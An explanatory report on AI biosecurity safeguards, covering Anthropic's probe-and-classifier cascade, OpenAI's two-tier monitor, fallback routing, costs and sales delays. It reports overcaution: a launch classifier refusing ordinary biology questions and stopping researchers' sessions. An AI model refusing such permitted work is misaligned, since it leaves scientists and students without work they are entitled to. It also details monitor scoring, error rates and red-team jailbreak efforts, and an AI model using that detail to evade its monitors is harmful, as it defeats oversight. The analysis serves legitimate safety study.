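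Running the probe takes very little computing because the model has already produced the activations. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

A basic probe is too jumpy for this job, since one unusual token can produce a very high score and stop a harmless answer. The researchers therefore smooth the scores during training. If z(t) is the total before σ converts it, the smoothed score is the average over the latest 16 tokens:

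```
smoothed(t) = [ z(t) + z(t−1) + ... + z(t−15) ] / 16
```

Suppose 15 tokens score −3 each and one scores +9. The +9 alone would mean a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −2.25, which means about 10%, so the isolated spike has little effect. If the text is harmful, the scores should stay high over many tokens and the average will rise. The probe stopped fewer attacks with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives older tokens less and less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

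The other change deals with a problem in the training data. Each training exchange has a single label, but a harmful exchange may begin in exactly the same way as a harmless one. With ordinary training, the probe would learn to give that shared opening a probability of about 50%, although nothing in it is harmful yet. The researchers avoid this by giving each token a different weight in training:

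```
weight(t) = exp( smoothed(t) ) / sum of exp( smoothed(s) ) over all tokens s
```

Tokens with high scores get nearly all the weight. The probe can therefore give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange without a penalty, as long as its score rises once the harmful part begins. But a high score anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a large penalty. This matches how the system operates, since a single high score is enough to interrupt an answer. Probes with both changes stopped more attacks than probes with only one, and those with neither did worst.

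### Combining the two scores

When the probe passes an exchange on, the larger classifier reads the text and produces its own score. The system then combines the two:

```
final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score
```

Both scores are totals from before the conversion to a probability, so they can be negative. If the probe gives +2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −1) = 0.65. The system blocks the exchange if the final score is above its cut-off. The probe decides which exchanges get a closer check, and it also has slightly more than half of the weight in the final score.

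Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. The probe uses the chatbot's internal calculations, while the classifier is a separate model that uses only the text. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, their scores agreed less than those of two text classifiers did, and the combination stopped more attacks than either one alone. The researchers chose how to weight the two scores using the same data they reported results on, which probably makes the combination look slightly better than it is. Equal weights did almost as well, though, so this is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

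The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, even though Anthropic had set each of them to block 0.1% of WildChat. The probe also depends on the activations of one model, so Anthropic needs to train a new probe for each model it protects this way.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| Design | What checks every exchange | What checks suspicious exchanges | Share of real traffic refused |
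|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | One classifier for requests and a smaller one for answers | Nothing further | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier that sees the question and the answer | Nothing further | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | A small exchange classifier | A larger one, on about 10% of traffic | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | A linear probe | A larger classifier together with the probe, on about 5.5% of traffic | 0.050% |

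The final design refuses slightly more than the two before it, so its main advantages are its lower cost and its resistance to attack. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the older design. Much of that drop must have come from something other than the new design, such as different training data or a different cut-off, because the researchers' own version of the older design refused only 0.073%.

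These results are for classifiers that target a narrow range of weapons help. Anthropic's August 2026 post about Fable 5 describes a classifier with a much broader constitution, but does not specify whether that classifier uses the same probe and stages.

### OpenAI's two-tier monitor

OpenAI also runs a check that takes little compute before one that takes more, but its first check only identifies the topic. According to the GPT-5 system card, a fast *topical classifier* determines whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a *reasoning monitor*, a language model that works through the case before giving a verdict, determines which category of OpenAI's biological threat taxonomy the answer belongs to, if any. That determines whether the user can see the answer. The two tiers cover all traffic to GPT-5's reasoning models, and they check the user's messages, the model's use of external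 tools and its final answers.

OpenAI published the error rates of both tiers. It had measured them for ChatGPT agent, and then used the same screening models for GPT-5.

| Tier | What it has to detect | Share of these cases it catches | Share of its flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor, on difficult examples | Weaponization or dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

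About a quarter of the conversations that the topical classifier sends to the reasoning monitor are not about biology. This does users little harm, since the monitor can still clear those conversations. The 4% of biology conversations that the classifier misses are more worrying because the monitor never checks them.

OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed about 16% of the dangerous conversations in its test, and about 35% of the conversations it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard by including successful jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and cases on the border between high-risk and low-risk research, so the monitor's error rates on ordinary traffic could be quite different. The figures are from 2025 and don't measure how well OpenAI's later monitors work.

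Anthropic's probe looks for harmful exchanges, so most ordinary biology can pass without a closer check. OpenAI's topical classifier sends nearly all biology to the reasoning monitor. This takes more work for each biology question but leaves the difficult judgement to a more capable system. OpenAI's monitor also sorts answers into categories, while Anthropic's classifier gives a single score. The categories should make it easier to offer vetted scientists a less restricted service, in which OpenAI permits dual-use help and still blocks weaponization.

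OpenAI has started to use activations for screening too. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added "activation classifiers" to detect cyber abuse.

Google DeepMind and xAI have disclosed too little about their filters for outsiders to tell whether either company's screening is stricter or more accurate than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

### What happens to a blocked request

Anthropic's classifiers originally just blocked the request, and customers who built software on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had to handle the block themselves. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* advised them to detect blocks and resend the requests to the older Sonnet 4. It also warned that the filters sometimes flagged harmless technical material, such as encoded data or very complicated instructions, because such material resembled an attempt to hide something.

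When a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the system automatically runs the same request on an Opus model instead. At launch in June 2026, the fallback model was Opus 4.8 (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). By September, flagged biology requests went to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8.

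The user sees a notice that the model has switched, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic suggests editing the message first. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to rewrite the request or send it to a weaker model.

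Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, since someone with a harmless question still gets an answer. This lets Anthropic block more broadly than if every flag ended in a refusal. However, fallback protects against misuse only if the weaker model gives much less dangerous help. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5 or Opus 5.5* argues that Opus 5 is less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5 therefore has no further fallback for biology questions, but its own safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.8, can still block a request. Opus 5.5, which has broad safeguards like Fable 5's, also falls back to Opus 5 for dual-use requests.

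Companies that use Claude through its API, the interface for building software on the model, don't get this switching by default. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, their software receives a normal response marked as a refusal, with a category, which for biology is "bio". Developers can have Anthropic retry the request on a model it recommends, or list up to three models to try in order. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic's system usually sends later messages in the conversation directly to the weaker model. This avoids paying for another attempt that the classifier would probably block, but the weaker model also answers harmless follow-up questions.

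A classifier can also interrupt Fable 5 partway through an answer. If the software displays text as it arrives, the fallback model continues from what Fable 5 has already written. Otherwise, the system leaves out the unfinished text, and the fallback model answers the request from the beginning.

Anthropic charges for a biology request even if the classifier blocks it before Fable 5 writes anything, and charges separately for the fallback answer. It does this to make large-scale attempts to defeat the safeguards more expensive. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same point, and says this is because its false positive rate is lower in biology. That rate depends on how Anthropic defines a false positive, so a scientist with a legitimate dual-use question may still pay for a refusal.

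### Review of the account

After OpenAI's monitors stop a response, the company runs an automated review and brings in human reviewers, including experts in biological threats, when needed. OpenAI can ban users who try to create a biological threat, tries to stop them from returning with other accounts, and may notify the police in extreme cases.

OpenAI's safety argument depends on this layer because the company doesn't expect the others to stop every harmful answer. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reasons that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help with many steps, so one answer that gets through is less worrying than sustained access. An attacker who keeps asking would also give OpenAI more chances to notice. This is plausible for a novice who needs guidance over weeks or months. An expert who lacks only one or two pieces of information would need fewer questions, leaving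 less evidence for account review.

A user can also gather information over several conversations, none of which looks dangerous alone. OpenAI acknowledged this risk for GPT-5 but considered it low, because novices in its own test of the safeguards did not gain significant uplift.

Account review is more difficult when people use OpenAI's models through another company's product, because OpenAI may see only the developer's account and not know which customer sent a request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced an identifier that developers can attach to each customer, so that it can block one customer without cutting off the rest. If OpenAI detects repeated harmful biology requests, it recommends that the developer use this identifier, and it may withdraw access if the developer refuses. For customers it has flagged, OpenAI may also hold back each answer until the monitor has checked the whole answer.

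Some business customers have agreements under which OpenAI does not keep the model's answers. OpenAI still screens these answers for dangerous biology and can act when it detects some, but its reviewers would have less material to work out what a user was trying to do.

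## What the safeguards cost to run, and the sales they delay

Most published figures on the cost of biological safeguards come from Anthropic, and most of them concern computing. The company's researchers and its chief executive have given figures of 23.7%, "close to 5%" and 3.5% for its classifiers. Each is a share of a different total, so the three can't be read as a steady fall over one year.

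### Computing

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues reported that screening added 23.7% to the inference cost of the Anthropic model it protected. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, trained to block help with chemical weapons. A biology classifier of the same size should cost about the same to run, since the cost depends on its size and how much text it reads.

Outside red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking a different version, a prototype that used the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet and refused far more requests. The researchers tested the Haiku version with automated attacks, so the cost figure comes from a different system than the strongest evidence that the method worked.

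In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the classifiers account for close to 5% of total inference costs in some models, and that they cut into Anthropic's margins. His total includes the cost of screening, while the 23.7% is a share of the cost before screening.

The 3.5% figure, also from January 2026, is the easiest of the three to misread. Cunningham and colleagues found that their final design needed 3.5% as much computing as the previous generation of classifiers, not 3.5% of the computing needed to run the model.

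Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on inference before it adds any safeguards. The three figures would then imply these yearly costs:

```
23.7% of the original cost:   0.237 × $1 billion           = $237 million
5% of the new total:          (0.05 ÷ 0.95) × $1 billion   ≈ $53 million
3.5% of the 23.7%:            0.035 × 0.237 × $1 billion   ≈ $8 million
```

In the second line, the original $1 billion is the other 95% of the bill, so the total comes to about $1.053 billion.

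The third line is only a rough estimate because it combines figures from two papers whose earlier systems differ. Sharma and colleagues measured the 23.7% with Haiku-based classifiers. The "previous generation" in the later paper used Claude Haiku 3.5 to check requests and a smaller model to check answers, and it protected Claude Sonnet 3.7. If that system added less than 23.7%, the final design would cost less than $8 million. The model being protected also matters, because a classifier costs the same to run whichever model it protects, so its share of the bill is smaller for a more expensive model.

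With the same caution, the example extends to all four of the designs that Cunningham and colleagues compared.

| Design | Computing, relative to the older classifiers | Yearly cost in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | $237 million |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | $356 million |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8% | $66 million |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | $8 million |

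Adding a cheap first check explains only part of the drop from $356 million to $66 million. The researchers had also switched to a newer small model and made their software more efficient, and the updated classifier alone cut the cost to a third of the original. Adding the first check then cut the remaining cost by a little under half.

The $66 million for the staged design is fairly close to the $53 million that Amodei's figure implies. That would make sense if some of Anthropic's models were using a similar design when he wrote, though he does not name the design. The final design was still running in a trial alongside the live system until the start of January 2026.

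Costs could rise again, because Fable 5's rules cover much more of biology than the classifiers in that trial did. If Anthropic screens Fable 5 in the same two stages, more conversations will probably need the expensive second check, especially if many customers are scientists.

Anthropic's accounts allow a rough estimate in dollars. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that the company spent more on computing capacity in the first half of 2026 than the $7.3 billion it spent in all of 2025. That presumably covers training as well as inference. If half of $7.3 billion went on inference, and safeguards took 5% of that across every model, they would have cost about $180 million in six months. That would be about 1% of revenue, which was $16.3 billion over the same period according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). The expense is noticeable,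 but a company growing this fast can afford it.

### Testers and staff

Companies also have to pay people to attack the safeguards. For the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for security flaws. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on how many of ten forbidden questions a participant got the model to answer. The researchers estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

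Cunningham and colleagues estimate that after testing the prototype, red-teamers spent another 1,736 hours on their final design, in about 198,000 attempts. Red-teamers made nearly 1.7 million attempts across all four designs.

At an assumed $100 an hour, 4,720 hours would be worth $472,000. Anthropic paid for results, not time, so its actual bill was probably quite different, but even several times that amount would be small compared with the cost of computing. Government institutes in the UK and the US and FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, also tested versions of the system outside the bounty programme.

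The payroll is harder to estimate. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and 14 of them worked on the infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. thezvi puts the company's headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. Some of the 29 are senior managers who can only have spent part of their time on the project, and the list leaves out many of the people needed for a biological safeguard, such as specialists who test each model and staff who review flagged accounts. No AI company appears to have published what it spends on either group.

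Training and testing a classifier costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million, while the computing cost of running it grows with traffic. A small developer could therefore find the testing and the experts a heavier burden than the 5%.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that about 6% of the computing Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. This figure covers all safety research and is a share of research computing, so it can't be added to the classifiers' share of inference.

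### Keeping customers' conversations

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for its Mythos and Fable models for 30 days. Many business customers were used to *zero data retention*, an arrangement in which the AI company stores nothing after answering. Investment banks and law firms, for example, send material they may have promised to keep confidential.

Anthropic said the rule was mainly meant to detect new kinds of cyberattack. But the records cover every subject, and reviewers who suspect an attempt to make a biological weapon also need to see what the user asked over days or weeks. It isn't possible to say how much of the rule's cost comes from guarding against biological weapons.

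Anthropic warned that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors did not follow, and OpenAI announced a zero-retention option in August, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. By then Anthropic had said that it would not extend the policy to its latest Opus model, but this did not satisfy customers who wanted its stronger models.

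According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, Anthropic announced a replacement in September after spending hundreds of hours designing it with customers. An early version followed on 23 November. Customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but they can store them with their own cloud provider and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software periodically scans the records for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, it sends the customer the details and sends Anthropic an alert that leaves out the conversation.

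Anthropic does not charge for the system, and it expects the cloud provider's storage fees to be "immaterial". The larger drawback may be the limits on what its reviewers can see. The arrangement should work well when a bank's employee misuses the bank's account, because the bank has a strong reason to investigate. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker then holds the evidence and decides how to respond.

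The effect on sales is uncertain. thezvi lists Fable's data retention among several reasons why he thinks Anthropic struggled in the third quarter of 2026, along with customers' dislike of some Opus models and a strong release from OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45% over three months to $16.8 billion. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*, the Financial Times reported that analysts and investors mainly blamed Fable's slow adoption on its high price, and pointed out that cheaper models could do most everyday work. Neither account gives a figure for sales lost to the retention rule.

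### Delayed releases

A safeguard can cost an AI company far more by delaying a release than by using computing power, because new models bring in much of the company's revenue and a rival may launch in the meantime. But no company appears to have published how many sales it has lost or postponed because of biological safeguards.

Clear cases of safeguards delaying sales are also hard to find. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Anthropic's safety team raised a warning only days before the company released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A warning that late leaves little time to add a safeguard, so a company that takes it seriously may have to postpone a launch its customers are expecting. The report is evidence of pressure on the schedule, but it doesn't show that Anthropic lost sales.

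Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with a broad biology block rather than wait for a more precise classifier, offers a better idea of what is at stake. The Financial Times used data from Ramp, a payments company, on the spending of 70,000 businesses. More than two months after the launch, Fable 5 accounted for about 11% of what they spent on Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. If Fable's share was the same among all of Anthropic's customers, its weekly sales would have been roughly:

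```
0.11 × $47 billion ÷ 52 ≈ $100 million
0.11 × $65 billion ÷ 52 ≈ $140 million
```

A four-week delay would then have postponed about $400 million to $550 million of spending on Fable 5. Even the low end is more than the $180 million that screening might have cost in half a year.

There are reasons to expect lost sales to be smaller than this figure, which is not an estimate of them. Many customers would have used an Opus model while they waited, and a new model takes time to reach its usual share. A model that could answer biology questions from the first day might also have sold better to scientists. But a customer who moves to a rival during the delay may not come back. The calculation still shows why a company might prefer to launch on time with a crude block, which shifts the burden onto the researchers whose questions it stops.

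### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic lost some of those weeks anyway, because US Commerce Department export restrictions imposed soon after the launch kept Fable 5 off the market for about 18 days. The government approved its relaunch on 1 July. Anthropic also disabled Mythos 5, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

The same rough method puts 18 days of Fable 5 sales at $260 million to $350 million. Again, some of that money would have gone to Anthropic's other models, and new customers had little time to adopt Fable 5 before it became unavailable.

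It is unclear from the published accounts whether biology played any part in the suspension. Reuters describes export restrictions without naming a dangerous capability, and International Business Times mentions only national security concerns. SecureBio writes that a similar emergency over biological capabilities could happen later, which is weak evidence that biology was not involved in this one.

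The suspension is therefore not a cost of biological safeguards. If SecureBio is right that the government acted on doubts about the model's safeguards, the suspension may even be a reason to spend more on safeguards in general, because a company that could have settled those doubts quickly might have kept its model on sale.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe these trade-offs to potential investors because it planned to sell shares to the public. Reuters saw a draft of the prospectus in September, and the public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October.

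According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors in the draft that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and it did not disclose how much it spent. It called the work "resource-intensive" and said it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff. It also said it believed the market would reward safe systems. That may prove true, but Anthropic's experience with data retention suggests that some large customers will object to a safeguard that inconveniences them.

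Anthropic also said in the draft that new models drive customers' usage and therefore its revenue, so a delay could hurt sales. It described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the public filing that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

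Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that if dangerous abilities come to light only after release, it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Anthropic gave investors no assurance that it would avoid this. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company also admits that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe to release, may fail to identify abilities that it should restrict, and checks customers' identities more thoroughly in some sales channels than in others. Attackers might get around its classifiers, and someone might switch them off by accident.

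Anthropic's IPO filing gives designing biological weapons as an example of misuse, alongside cyberattacks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The strongest language about lost revenue concerns events in February, when the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned that these events could cause "material revenue losses". It also warned that measures like the June export restrictions could cause "significant reputational harm".

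Such warnings are weak evidence of how likely a loss is. Companies going public routinely list every risk they can think of, partly because investors can sue over one they omit. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic instead understated both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. A company trying to sell shares has a reason to do that.

Investors will also have limited power to object to the cost. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and a trust with no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. Outside shareholders who wanted to save the 5% could not easily force Anthropic to switch off its classifiers, though the founders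 and the board could still decide to do so.

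## Legitimate biology blocked by mistake

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a crude block on biology, which avoided delaying the release but also blocked users with harmless questions. The company said at the time that it expected this. It has since reduced the number of blocks considerably, but Fable still can't do most professional biology.

### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company's earlier classifiers had covered a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, the models beat specialised protein software at predicting how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapies use this kind of virus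 to deliver treatment, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In August, it described the launch block as covering "almost all biology queries" and said the alternative was a delay of weeks or months.

This is a fairly strong defence of the launch. If Anthropic had delayed Fable 5, biologists would have spent those weeks using an Opus model, which is roughly what happened anyway, and everyone else would have waited too. The argument is weaker for customers who paid for Fable 5 because Anthropic had promoted it for drug discovery, or who had their work interrupted. A delay would also have given the company a stronger commercial reason to finish the better classifier quickly.

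At launch, Anthropic said its safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, citing early data. That figure covers cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model's abilities as well as biology and chemistry. It is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology. The 5% claim could still be true if 3% of sessions involved biology and the classifier interrupted every one.

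### What users ran into

Journalists quickly found obvious mistakes. According to Silicon Canals, testers at The Verge and Business Insider saw Fable 5 pass the question "What are mitochondria" to Opus 4.8. It did the same with questions about mRNA vaccines, basic cancer mechanisms and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases.

Silicon Canals also describes a researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, who found that the classifier flagged essentially the first message of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifier may have reacted to files or stored memory rather than to anything the researcher typed. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that it flagged the word "cancer".

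Some of the anger was about a separate limit on help with developing AI, which Anthropic had at first planned to apply without telling users. Behnam Neyshabur, a former principal scientist at Anthropic, mocked the model for refusing to help people "working on AI for cancer", according to pharmaphorum. He also joked that it became "a bit dumb" at the AI part of Alzheimer's research, which fits the limit on AI development. Fortune (2026) confirms that the biology fallbacks were visible from the start and that Anthropic expected the AI limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

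Complaints like these don't show how often the classifier blocked legitimate questions, because people rarely post about the ones that were answered. An unsigned study from June, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to measure this more systematically. It took the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The testers sent every question separately to Fable 5 and to Opus 4.8, and instructed the models to reply with only the letter of the answer.

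| Subject | Questions that Fable 5's classifier blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The classifier blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. One was about natural selection in giraffes, and another was about how muscles recover after intense exercise. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, including the virology questions.

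The 36% figure depends on the testers' choice of subjects and would have been higher with more biology and less philosophy. The results for individual subjects are more informative, although 15 questions is a small sample. The study emphasises that the classifier blocked school biology more often than virology, but if the underlying block rates were equal, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about one time in ten. There is stronger evidence that the classifier did not treat coursework as clearly safer than virology. A block on nearly all biology would be expected to produce this result, so the test mostly confirms Anthropic's description of the launch.

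In the study's setup, Claude Code responded to a blocked question with an error saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy, instead of sending the question to Opus. The testers warn that one such error could stop a much larger automated job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also reports that some users' sessions stopped partway through a task. Such an interruption can waste hours of work, whereas a student whose question about mitochondria is answered by Opus loses very little.

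The safeguards also made it harder for outsiders to measure the model's abilities. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. If the benchmark counted each block as a wrong answer, the classifier must have blocked roughly 40% of the questions.

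On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is a simple average over tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them:

```
(22.8 − 22.0) ÷ (22.8 − 17.6) = 0.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 15%
```

This figure is about three times the 5% of sessions that Anthropic mentioned, and it covers every kind of safeguard. The two figures are compatible because a benchmark of difficult professional tasks contains more sensitive material than ordinary use. Specialists can be blocked much more often than the average user.

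### The August retuning and Fable 5.2

Anthropic put a new biology classifier into its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, about eight weeks after the launch (counting the 18 days when Fable 5 was suspended). The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. Anthropic said it would let through more everyday health and study questions and give healthcare professionals more help with clinical tasks. Customers who used the model through other companies' cloud services had to wait longer.

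By then, The Next Web reports, the overblocking had become a running joke. One observer joked that even after the change, Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

Professional researchers gained much less. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds drug design to the list and says that the classifier catches "a large fraction" of dual-use biology, so some of these requests presumably get through. The page recommends against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology. An 85% cut across all users could therefore have changed almost nothing for a virologist.

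Anthropic's own results give some idea of what these researchers are missing. At launch, the company said its protein designers had sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, the version available to approved users. In blinded comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those from Opus models about 80% of the time. These are a company's claims about its own product, and a preferred hypothesis may still be wrong. But if the claims are roughly right, falling back to Opus is a serious loss for a drug researcher, though it hardly matters to a student.

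Fable 5.2 followed in November. Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing across three of its products, according to Help Net Security. The classifier still blocks most biology research tasks, and Anthropic directs biomedical organisations to apply for access to Mythos instead.

Of every 1,000 biology requests that the launch classifier stopped, 150 would still have triggered a fallback after the August update, and 90 would with Fable 5.2. These figures assume that Fable 5.1 blocked as much biology as Fable 5 did after that update, and that users kept asking the same questions. Neither assumption is certain. Some biologists may have stopped bringing their work to Fable, which would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier had not improved.

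### Refusal rates on real traffic

Anthropic's narrower classifiers blocked a much smaller share of real traffic. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and the 2026 system Cunningham and colleagues tested flagged 0.05% of traffic.

Neither figure applies to Fable 5's much broader block. They also can't be compared directly with the 5% that Anthropic gave for Fable 5, because they are shares of requests and the 5% is a share of sessions. A session can include many requests, and it counts as flagged if any one of them is. If every session had 20 requests and flags occurred at random, flagging 5% of sessions would mean flagging about 0.26% of requests. That is still about five times the 2026 rate, but far less than the hundredfold difference between the raw percentages.

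A very low refusal rate can still mean that nearly every block is a mistake. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, 10 of them truly harmful, and its classifier blocks 0.05% of the total, including all 10:

```
10,000,000 × 0.05%  = 5,000 blocks
10 ÷ 5,000          = 1 correct block in 500
```

The other 4,990 blocks stop harmless requests.

The blocks also don't fall evenly on all users. Suppose biologists send 0.5% of the requests and receive all of the blocks:

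```
10,000,000 × 0.5%   = 50,000 requests from biologists
5,000 ÷ 50,000      = 10% of their requests blocked
```

A company could truthfully report that it blocks one request in 2,000 while blocking one in ten requests from biologists. The rate for biologists depends heavily on their share of the traffic, as the next table shows for the same 5,000 blocks.

| Biologists' share of all requests | Number of requests they send | Share of their requests blocked |
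|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | 10% |
| 5% | 500,000 | 1% |

These figures are upper limits because some blocks would affect other people, such as chemists or programmers whose files trigger the classifier by mistake. Anthropic has not published a refusal rate for biologists alone, which would be more useful to a laboratory choosing a model than the average for all traffic.

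Blocking may still be worthwhile even if only one block in 500 is correct. If each mistaken block took ten minutes of someone's time, the 4,990 mistakes would waste about 830 hours, or 83 hours for each harmful request stopped. That is a small loss if even a tiny fraction of the harmful requests could have contributed to an attack that killed thousands of people. But ten minutes is an invented figure, and much too low for a drug researcher who has to use a weaker model for an entire project.

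### Why classifiers mistake ordinary research for a threat

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their classifiers private, so outsiders can see that a request failed but often not why. LatchBio, which makes data software for biologists, tested six classifiers that anyone can download. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* reports how each one labeled 40 routine research tasks and 33 red-team tasks, which involved disguised pathogen genomes, dual-use genetic constructs or ways to evade DNA screening. LatchBio put each task's data, such as gene sequences, directly into the text, ran every task three times and used the majority result.

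Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier, caught the most red-team tasks but also blocked more than half of the legitimate ones. The table includes three other classifiers, with counts calculated from LatchBio's percentages.

| Classifier | Legitimate tasks refused, out of 40 | Red-team tasks caught, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 22 | 25 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 11 | 8 |
| Nemotron | 5 | 3 |
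| Shieldstral, at its strictest setting | More than 20 | 8 |

The other two, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, refused 14 and 11 of the legitimate tasks. LatchBio gives Nemotron an overall accuracy of about 28%, but the figures in the table imply it was right on 38 of 73 tasks, or 52%, so the overall scores may be unreliable.

The classifiers often seemed to be triggered by alarming names. Five of the six blocked work on a mosquito gene drive against malaria, a set of tools for engineering *Salmonella*, and a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells. Four blocked work on an Ebola diagnostic test. LatchBio suspects that the classifiers learned to associate these diseases with danger and gave too little weight to the researcher's purpose.

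The stated reasons partly support this. Over the repeated runs, Llama Guard 4 used the category that includes biological weapons 34 times for legitimate research but only 3 times for red-team tasks. It flagged most of the red-team tasks as code interpreter misuse, perhaps because they contained scripts or sequence files. Qwen3Guard labelled the malaria gene drive as sexual content.

Mistral's Shieldstral scored the legitimate tasks as more dangerous on average (0.072) than the red-team tasks (0.005). Given one task of each kind at random, it would rate the red-team task as more dangerous only 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Moving the cut-off for blocking would not fix this, because the classifier ranks requests in the wrong order.

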